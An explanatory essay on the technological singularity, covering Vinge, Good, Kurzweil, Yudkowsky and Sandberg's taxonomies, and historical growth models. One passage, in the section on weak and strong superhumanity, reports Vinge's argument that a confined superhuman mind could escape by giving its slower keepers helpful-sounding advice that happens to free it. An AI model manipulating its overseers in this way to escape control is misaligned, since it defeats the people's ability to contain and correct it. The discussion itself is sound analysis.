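# The technological singularity as a break in history: what Vinge and later writers claimed, and the objections

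## What Vinge meant by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is the idea that people will one day use technology to create intelligence greater than their own, and that this would end history as people have known it. A posthuman era would follow, shaped by beings far more capable than present humans. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, named the idea and wrote its best-known statement. Other writers have since used the name for different ideas, and Vinge's own version combines several claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

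### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The earliest use of the word that Vinge knew of is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Von Neumann was one of the great mathematicians of the century and a pioneer of computing. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

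This is Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase, though people often quote it as von Neumann's forecast, and it doesn't specify what would cause the singularity. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann directly on a nearly opposite worry, that people's interests might change and their curiosity about science might cease. In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so approaches no limit. Ulam does not say whether von Neumann intended the allusion, but both men were mathematicians and would very likely have noticed it.

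The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought someone would probably build one within the twentieth century.

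The first step of the explosion follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at designing machines. The definition does not establish how large the later steps would be or how quickly they would come. Good also touched on an idea that Vinge later made central. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, Good wrote, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

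### The 1983 column and the 1993 paper

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a conference panel in 1982. The following January he published the idea in a short column in the magazine *Omni*, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He complained, partly as a novelist, that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

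The full argument came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He gave it a single cause, the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and described four routes by which they might arrive:

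- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as one superhuman entity.
- The link between computers and people might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Discussions of the singularity tend to focus on the first route, but Vinge spent much of his paper on the others, which he called intelligence amplification and thought were very likely easier. He argued that the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans, so building on what people can do should be easier than first working out what people are and then building a machine that is all of that. He proposed allowing human-computer teams into chess tournaments, and guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get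 full marks on any written intelligence test.

In *Singularity*, a message to an internet mailing list, Vinge (1998) later added to his list what he called fine-grained distributed systems, which are large numbers of small processors that communicate with one another. He ranked a very fast transition by this route as the most likely outcome, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet.

For the network routes, nobody can say where the threshold lies. In the same message, Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 conference who thought that one version, in which humanity and its machines form a single superorganism, had happened centuries ago. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) came close to agreeing when he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". But if this sort of collective intelligence counts, superhuman intelligence has existed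 for a long time without ending the human era. A definition that picks out a break in history has to be stricter. In a later talk, Vinge (2010) said the singularity would come when people create, or become, creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". A company or a scientific community outdoes each of its members at many things, but it is much less clear that it meets this definition.

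Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid being accused of setting a moving deadline, Vinge named specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The hardware estimates behind this varied enormously. At a 1992 workshop run by Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that machines were ten to forty years from matching the raw computing power of the brain. That gives a range of 2002 to 2032, very close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest existing computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers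 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this second group was right, the singularity might never come. He also expected the software to be hard to write, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

Vinge did not revise the window afterwards. In comments from 2003, included in the reprint of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he still found it reasonable. In 2010, when friends asked whether the world was on schedule, he told them he stood by it. As of December 2026, the window has four years left.

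### What Vinge added

In his 1993 paper, Vinge noted that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" but seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress that keeps accelerating. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

Vinge attributed the acceleration Ulam had reported to greater-than-human intelligence, and he thought this cause indispensable. In a 2008 interview with Orban, which appears in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he reduced the singularity to "making or becoming things that are smarter than humans". Without that, he added, progress probably won't become too fast for people to understand. He seems to have reasoned that human minds limit progress, because tools and design problems grow more complex until the people in charge of them can no longer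 cope, and progress then levels off.

Good had imagined a machine that people might keep docile and put to use. Vinge replied that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people. He compared people with animals in this way throughout his writing on the subject. In 2005 he considered earlier upheavals, including the printing press, agriculture and fire, and chose the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom as perhaps the closest analogy. He may have preferred it because the rise of humankind, unlike printing, brought a new kind of agent into the world, which then caused most of the important changes on Earth.

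In the 1993 paper, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity, but a few pages later he wrote that "the intellectual runaway" is its essence. Superhumanity could exist without a runaway if a superhuman mind went a long time without managing to build a better one.

He settled the matter in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the idea. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, reports inviting 34 people to comment, of whom 13 did. In his reply Vinge brought his position down to two points:

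1. If technical progress continues for another few years, the creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality.
2. The existence of superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than the advances of the past.

Neither includes speed. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the commentators, treated a near-vertical rise in the rate of progress as a separate part of the singularity idea, Vinge replied that he considered it "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence.

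This is much more modest than Vinge's language in 1993, when he had all the previous rules thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye". The second point is also weaker than what he had told Kelly (1995) in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*. There he called his idea "very narrow". If people ever make machines as smart as humans, he said, it is a small leap to machines that are smarter, and that is the end of the human era. But he ended by saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". In 1998 he defended as very credible the milder claim that things would be less understandable than before. He kept the stronger claim, that they would be completely unknowable, as an intuition for which he admitted he had no decisive argument.

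### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind might be greater than human when he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. He called one of them weak superhumanity, meaning a mind that differs from a human one only in running much faster. He thought most speculation had focused on this kind, which he found the less interesting of the two. To show how such a mind could escape, he compared it to a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise helpful-sounding advice that would happen to set them free.

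For a mind sped up a million times, one week on the outside is about 19,000 years. Vinge guessed that such a mind would last only "a few weeks of outside time" before it burned out, perhaps because nothing in a human mind equips it for tens of thousands of years of thinking.

Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to describe precisely, and used a dog as an example. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. He clearly expected that it would not, since the extra speed would only produce more dog thoughts. If someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, the result might be different, and that rewiring separates strong superhumanity from weak.

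Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds could probably communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than human speech and writing allow. At high enough rates, the boundaries between minds would begin to blur. These minds might copy or merge parts of a self, or enlarge and shrink a self to suit the problem.

The dog example makes a fair case that speed cannot always substitute for structure, but it does not show that there is a kind of mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's. Perhaps human thought, extended by language, writing and mathematics, is already general enough that with more time and memory it could understand anything that any mind can. Several of Vinge's critics in 1998 thought something like this, and much of the dispute over whether humans could understand posthuman affairs depends on this question.

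The distinction also makes it harder to say what counts as a singularity. One scenario in the 1998 debate involved uploads, human minds copied into computers. Vinge wrote that uploads in their most conservative form, running at higher speed, would be only weakly superhuman. Their minds would not become much greater, and even if they were immortal they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". To everyone else, however, they would be a form of superhumanity. Such a world might change very fast but still be recognisably human to anyone patient enough to follow it.

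### A place where a smooth model fails

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The familiar example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero from above. A function can also have a singularity where its value stays finite. The graph of |x|, the size of x regardless of its sign, is a V that reaches its lowest value, zero, at x = 0. The slope jumps there from −1 to +1 and is undefined at zero itself. Someone who had seen only the left arm of the V could find a rule that predicts it perfectly, but that rule would give wrong values past zero.

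Vinge had this broader sense in mind. In 1998 he explained the metaphor as "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, given to programmers in April 2005, Vinge (2005) repeated that it was not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite. That September he described it more technically as the loss of "some regularity property". He told one of the 1998 commentators that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something goes to infinity, which he "certainly did not mean". He rather liked "the transcendence" as a replacement, though he noticed that it sounded religious.

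Vinge's singularity requires only a point at which the old description stops working. A common objection is that nothing physical can grow without limit, so any singularity must be an artefact of a formula. That may well be right about certain curves, but it doesn't refute Vinge's version, which doesn't depend on limitless growth.

Vinge also drew on the physics of black holes. A black hole has a singularity at its centre, where the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down, according to a passage from Stephen Hawking quoted by the Long Now Foundation. The event horizon is the boundary around the singularity from behind which no light escapes. Vinge's 1983 column referred to the singularity, but the event horizon better fits much of what he wanted to convey, that people on this side cannot see what lies on the other. By the 2008 interview, he was speaking of an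 event horizon himself.

Vinge told Orban that he talked to Moravec on the day he used the term "singularity" on the 1982 panel, and that Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the transition would be smooth and quite intelligible for those taking part, and he intended to "ride that curve" himself. The horizon comparison supports his point. According to general relativity, an astronaut who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special on crossing the horizon; only the people who stay behind lose sight of anything. Vinge granted much of this in 2008, when he said his claims about unintelligibility might be right and still be moot if people become smarter themselves along the way. On that reading, the singularity is a break for anyone who remains as humans are now, but perhaps not for those who become smarter.

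### Four separate claims

Vinge's writings contain at least four claims about what superhuman minds would do to history. The first is that change would become much faster, because greater intelligence would drive it and might create still greater intelligence. The second is that people could not foresee the results. Neither claim implies the other. Astronomers can accurately predict the path of a comet moving at tens of kilometres a second, while nobody can forecast how a language will end up after centuries of slow drift. Weak superhumanity might be enough to make change much faster, but Vinge's argument that the results would be beyond understanding relies on strong superhumanity.

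A third claim is that superhuman minds could continue progress in the arts and sciences past the point where human minds would stop. Vinge was responding to the biologist Gunther Stent, who had argued in 1969 that such progress was coming to an end. The pace hardly matters to this claim, because progress that took ten thousand years would refute Stent as well as progress that took an afternoon.

The last claim is that new things would keep appearing after the singularity. Vinge saw that this was not guaranteed. He wrote in 1993 that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, so a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing. Similarly, a civilisation might get past every limit that Stent described and still, much later, run out of new things to do.

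## How later writers changed the meaning of the term

By the late 1990s, people were using Vinge's term for ideas he had not proposed, often for several at once. A good argument against one of these ideas may not apply to the others, so several writers tried to distinguish them.

### The debate of 1998

Robin Hanson wrote that people had held thousands of conversations about the singularity but rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. He organised his debate around a single version, Vinge's, in the hope of doing better.

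The 34 people invited to comment included I. J. Good and Gunther Stent, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian. None of these six did. The thirteen who commented included Hanson himself, the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin, and several transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human limits. Vinge replied to all thirteen. An open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, where many transhumanists met. So most of the people who examined the idea already took it seriously, and Hanson was almost the only one to bring an economist's view of growth.

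Even this group disagreed about what it was discussing. Benford wrote about the majority of humanity, who he thought would take no part. Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford, wrote mainly about how new technology spreads between rich and poor. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was good and practically inevitable.

Nick Bostrom tried to separate the claims. His comment, which More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*, distinguishes three things that people might mean by "the singularity":

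- Verticality: a point in time at which technology begins to develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, Bostrom wrote, but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress shot upwards, but people had predicted the results rather well, one could say either that no singularity had taken place or that one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but wanted people to settle it to avoid talking past one another. It mattered to his own position because he took superintelligence seriously but doubted that the results would be unpredictable.

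Bostrom and Vinge agreed about one case for different reasons. Bostrom imagined a world with advanced nanotechnology, which could build almost anything molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. He thought this would not bring a singularity, because the design work would be enormous and several years would pass before people made most things this way. Vinge's reason was that he expected progress to level off without superhuman minds. Bostrom seems to have been judging by the speed of change, while Vinge was asking whether human minds could keep progress going at all. Vinge's reason would still have applied if the new manufacturing had spread in a month, but Bostrom's would not.

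The Australian scholar Damien Broderick, who called the event "the Spike", reported another division in his comment, also in the collection that More and Vita-More edited. He said Sandberg had found three kinds of singularity in circulation. The first is a transcension, in which people turn themselves into something completely different and unknowable, through augmentation or uploading. The second is an inflection point, where the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. The third is a prediction horizon, or "Wall", a date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what happens.

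A prediction horizon is a limit on what people today can foresee, and it implies little about what lies beyond. Transcension is a claim about future beings and their powers, which in the grandest versions include creating universes and rewriting the laws of physics. The two are easy to confuse because both place something unknowable in the future, but Broderick thought this resemblance was only a side effect of our ignorance. Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had wanted to convey.

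The inflection point is close to the opposite of what most people mean by a singularity, since it is the moment when progress stops speeding up. Sandberg later gave the standard equation for it:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Here X is how much people know, K is everything there is to know and r is a constant. While X is small, knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then slows as the remaining discoveries run out. The curve is smooth throughout, so the only change at the singularity is that progress stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

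### Kurzweil's smooth curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil probably did more than anyone else to popularize the word, but he used it in a sense far from Vinge's. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition does not mention superhuman minds. Kurzweil expected them to emerge and speed progress further, but he treated them as part of a much longer acceleration that began with the evolution of life.

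He also wrote that, mathematically, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates would stay finite, although extraordinarily large. Before the middle of the century, growth would become so steep that it looked vertical, and the changes would seem to rupture history, but only to people who had not enhanced themselves. Those who merged with their technology would grow smarter along with it and keep up. Moravec had said much the same to Vinge in 1982, and expected to keep up himself.

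If the break is only apparent, a pure exponential curve cannot determine when it appears. On a graph that ends in 1900, a quantity that doubles every ten years looks flat for a long time and then bends sharply upwards near the end of the nineteenth century. If the graph ends in 2100, the nineteenth century looks flat and the bend comes near the end of the twenty-first. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but a pure exponential has no knee. The date has to come from a limit on how much change people can absorb. Such limits surely exist, and Kurzweil thought that unenhanced humans would at some point be unable to think fast enough to keep up, but his graphs of past milestones and computing power do not show where that point is.

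Kurzweil traced his view back to von Neumann. He interpreted Ulam's sentence about accelerating progress to mean that progress is exponential and that exponential growth eventually becomes explosive. Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating, which is true of many curves besides exponentials. Kurzweil's claim also depends on different evidence from Vinge's. If technological growth slowed permanently next year, Kurzweil would be wrong, but Vinge might still be right if someone later built a superhuman mind at the slower pace.

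### Yudkowsky's three schools

In 2007 Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the term's different meanings together into "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, written that year for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a stronger one.

- Accelerating change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have seen in their own lives will expect too little. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let people forecast fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.
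- The event horizon, the school of Vinge. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that smarter minds will make a future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as smart, which makes the future absolutely unpredictable.
- The intelligence explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds improved by technology can use their extra intelligence to improve minds further. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence surges until it meets physical limits.

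Yudkowsky compared the strong claim about an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each fission triggers, on average, more or less than one other. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 more, a single improvement would start a series of about ten in all before the process died out. With an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain over a hundred improvements.

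Yudkowsky says that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should be much faster than the old trend once such minds take over the work.

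The ideas of the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. The claim that superhuman minds will quickly improve themselves up to the limits of physics is a prediction about what those minds will do, so anyone who thinks their future is absolutely unpredictable cannot consistently make it.

This division improves on Bostrom's in one way, because it separates the modest and strong forms of each idea. Many objections work only against the strong forms. But the division is a little unfair to Vinge, whose 1993 paper included an intellectual runaway as well as a horizon. The milder claim he defended in 1998 is also much closer to the event horizon school's core claim than to its strong one.

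Yudkowsky refused to count the inflection point as a school. An old Extropian guide had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and he asked what made this moment interesting apart from the definition. He argued that a thesis needs premises that lead to a conclusion, and that this definition had neither. His criticism of the guide seems fair, but Sandberg's equation does have a premise, that there is only a finite amount to discover, and the eventual slowdown follows from it.

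### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg surveyed the field for a workshop in 2010 and counted nine meanings of the term. His paper, which More and Vita-More included in their collection, lists accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, an inflection point, and infinite progress in a finite time. He thought few people, if any, found the last plausible. Some of these meanings may imply others, but he warned that writers often treat as one thing developments that might merely happen at the same time. He found several meanings even in Vinge's 1993 paper.

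Sandberg then matched the meanings to models, some of which show how much the meanings can differ. One, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, produces superintelligence without acceleration. Human intelligence stays fixed at X, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line, a + bt, where t is time. The machines reach human level when t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate. People might still be surprised, because they notice differences in intelligence near their own level much more readily than differences far below it. Sandberg quoted Vinge's 2008 remark that "Yes, but only briefly" is probably the best answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans.

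Kay Hamacher's ordinary economic model, in which supply and demand adjust to each other in steps, produces a prediction horizon without any superhuman minds. The shapes of the two curves determine whether prices settle down, cycle or move chaotically. If they move chaotically, tiny errors in measuring today's market grow exponentially, so forecasts become useless after a certain time. This horizon is real, but it moves forward with the forecaster and does not mark the start of a new era.

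Sandberg also thought researchers could use historical growth data to test the claim that change is accelerating, because that should already be happening. The data probably cannot support or dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, which may depend on minds that do not yet exist. He noted a lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen, and thought this might be the most important problem in the field and the hardest.

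Some later academic work tried instead to find a common definition. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity happening by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. *Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of some specified quantity will accelerate, and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Such definitions give critics a specific claim to test. They also make acceleration essential, so a successful argument against accelerating growth would refute the whole hypothesis as defined, but not the straight-line model, in which machines overtake people without acceleration.

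The main readings differ in what they say would break, and in what would count against them:

| Reading | What breaks | What continues | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Humans' position as the most intelligent beings | Possibly everything else, including the pace of change | Technical progress goes on for centuries without producing a superhuman mind |
| Verticality | The pace of change | Possibly people's ability to foresee the results | The pace rises only gradually, or levels off |
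| Prediction or event horizon | People's ability to foresee what happens | Events themselves, which may run smoothly for those taking part | Detailed forecasts from before the horizon turn out to be right |
| Accelerating change | The sense of continuity, for people without enhancements | The smooth exponential trend | Growth slows for good before people feel any break |
| Intelligence explosion | The time it takes to create a better mind | The physical limits on intelligence | Each improvement leads on average to less than one more |
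| Transcension | Human nature and the limits of human power | Perhaps very little | Enhanced and uploaded people remain recognisably human |
| Inflection point | The speeding-up of progress | Progress itself, at a falling rate | Progress keeps accelerating indefinitely |

### Vinge's answer and Hanson's complaint

Vinge already had to choose among these readings in 1998. Early in the debate, he reduced his position to two points, which amount to superintelligence plus a mild version of the prediction horizon and leave out verticality.

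On 16 September, ten days into the open discussion, Hanson forwarded a message to the list in which Vinge repeated the two points. Vinge observed that discussions of his work had usually spread to "things quite different". His points did not specify or restrict the form of the posthuman world. For planning purposes he distinguished three cases: the singularity does not happen or nobody can recognise it, it comes in a hard takeoff, or it comes in a soft one. The two points are compatible with both kinds of takeoff. In his later notes on the 1993 paper, a hard takeoff takes a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades, perhaps more than a century.

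Hanson replied about half an hour later, "O.K. Uncle." He said he had chosen Vinge's concept to focus the discussion, wrongly assuming that it was specific enough to hold people's attention. To Hanson, Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would follow, but these were not part of his concept, and Hanson complained that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

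Much of Hanson's criticism is fair. The dates and the speed were a large part of what made the 1993 paper startling, and once Vinge left them out of the definition, objections to them no longer counted against the singularity itself. He also gave no way to measure whether progress had become "qualitatively less understandable". But the two points have more content than Hanson implied. Hanson himself had argued in the debate that humans could understand a great deal about minds much more capable than their own, which suggests that there was a claim to dispute. Vinge also partly defended his view on speed, explaining in his written replies that he expected a very fast transition mostly by analogy with past progress.

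## Whether the historical record of growth points to a break

Vinge's analogy with past progress and Kurzweil's graphs of it support the idea of a singularity only if that progress was heading towards a break. Writers have looked for one in world population, economic output and lists of great events, and they disagree mainly about which curve the numbers follow.

### Three curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years however large it is, so no date on the curve stands out.

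An S-curve, like the one from Sandberg's equation, starts out almost exactly like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. Its only special date is the inflection point.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is the quantity, t is time, k sets the pace, and e is a fixed number (not the base of natural logarithms). The percentage growth rate is k·x^e. If e is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is even slightly above zero, a bigger x grows faster, and x reaches infinity at a definite date:

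t* = x0^(−e)/(e·k)

where x0 is the starting value. With x0 = 1, k = 0.02 and e = 0.5, this gives 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential and an S-curve that also start at 1 and grow at first by 2 per cent a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth rate of the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
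| 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 5.1 | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve first doubles in 29 years, then in 21, then in 15. Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and infinitely many of these intervals add up to exactly 100 years.

After 20 years the three curves are still within 6 per cent of one another. Estimates of ancient populations are much less accurate than that, so it takes a long record to tell the curves apart. Even then, a good fit only shows which curve the quantity has followed so far.

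### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that a hyperbolic formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 per cent:

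N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people alive and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. This is the general equation with e very close to 1.

They expected this shape because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might do better against nature than a smaller one. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth and their numbers follow an S-curve. The fit also seemed stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were not entirely serious, though they were serious about the need to control population.

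The table sets the formula's values for the start of each year beside the approximate number of people actually alive.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For decades the formula predicted world population surprisingly well. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts population above the formula's prediction even in 1994, halfway to doomsday, although with the original paper's constants the prediction about matched the actual population by then.

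The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by half. The formula's rate for 1968 was only about 1.7 per cent, so the real population ran ahead of the formula for a while. But under the formula, the rate had to keep rising, to 2.1 per cent by about 1980 and 9 per cent by 2016. Anyone comparing growth rates instead of totals could have seen by 1980 that the formula was failing.

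The prediction failed because the process behind it changed. For most of history, a better way to grow wheat or raise sheep led to more people, who had more ideas. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces the failure to the slowdown in population growth in the 1960s, which broke this loop. People kept inventing things, but as they grew richer they had fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had thought that shrinking the average family to just over two children would be necessary but extraordinarily difficult. The world average is now close to that number.

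So a formula that had matched two thousand years of data was badly wrong within sixty years. The extrapolation went only a short way beyond the last data point, and Roodman thinks its failure should make anyone who forecasts the human future humbler. A hyperbolic trend can last only as long as the process that produces it, though this failure does not show that every such trend must fail.

### Economic output: several steps

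Growth in economic output has slowed much less than population growth, and output may be a better measure of people's capacity to invent. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, found that until the 1970s population grew hyperbolically and world output followed a steeper "quadratic-hyperbolic" curve, which rises with the inverse square of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The curve in the worked example has the same form.

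Robin Hanson thought that a series of exponential growth modes described the record better than a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he used estimates of world output that go back two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, while a combination of three exponentials had an error of 1.7 per cent. Hanson called the three modes hunting, farming and industry, and added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

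| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another mode sped up the economy by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". His estimates of when the next mode would arrive were far less precise. When he assumed that industry would multiply world output by as much as hunting or farming had, it should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from 2067 to 2120. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the economy to start doubling every month or faster within a century or so, with the transition taking less than five years.

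This would be a sharp break in the pace of history without anything becoming infinite. But the estimate rests on three ratios, and one of them compares economic growth with the growth of brains, though Hanson admitted the two are not directly comparable.

Hanson's preferred model has also done rather badly since. It puts the midpoint of the change from farming to industry in 2020, when the growth rate should have been halfway between those of the two modes, or about 5.5 per cent a year. At that rate, output would double in 12 or 13 years. By Roodman's figures, world output took from 2000 to 2019 to double. Hanson had run a similar test himself, fitting the model to data up to 1900 and using it to predict growth over the next century. It predicted a 22-fold increase, but the actual increase was 37-fold. A simpler model, the sum of four exponentials, predicted a 35-fold increase. Hanson preferred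 the three-mode model partly because he could not easily interpret the fourth exponential.

### Economic output: one curve with random shocks

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from the same hyperbolic equation as von Foerster but added random shocks that could speed up or hold back growth at every moment. A plague, for instance, might delay an invention by centuries, along with everything that depended on it. One of his simulated histories explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

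Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His estimate of e was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the data as he modelled them clearly favour hyperbolic over exponential growth. Most of the real record lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Under the model, starting from output in 2019, the chance that no explosion ever comes was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible. The median date of the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years.

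That tiny probability depends on the equation being right, and Roodman gives good reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data up to each date and checked whether it could predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations. Since 1990 it has been persistently lower than the model predicts. Random shocks should not produce long runs of errors in the same direction. Nineteenth-century growth looks like a break from the earlier pattern, and recent growth looks like a departure in the other direction.

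Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly estimates of population. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 each. For most of the period he is therefore fitting much the same population history as von Foerster did, and the link between technology and population that shaped that history no longer holds.

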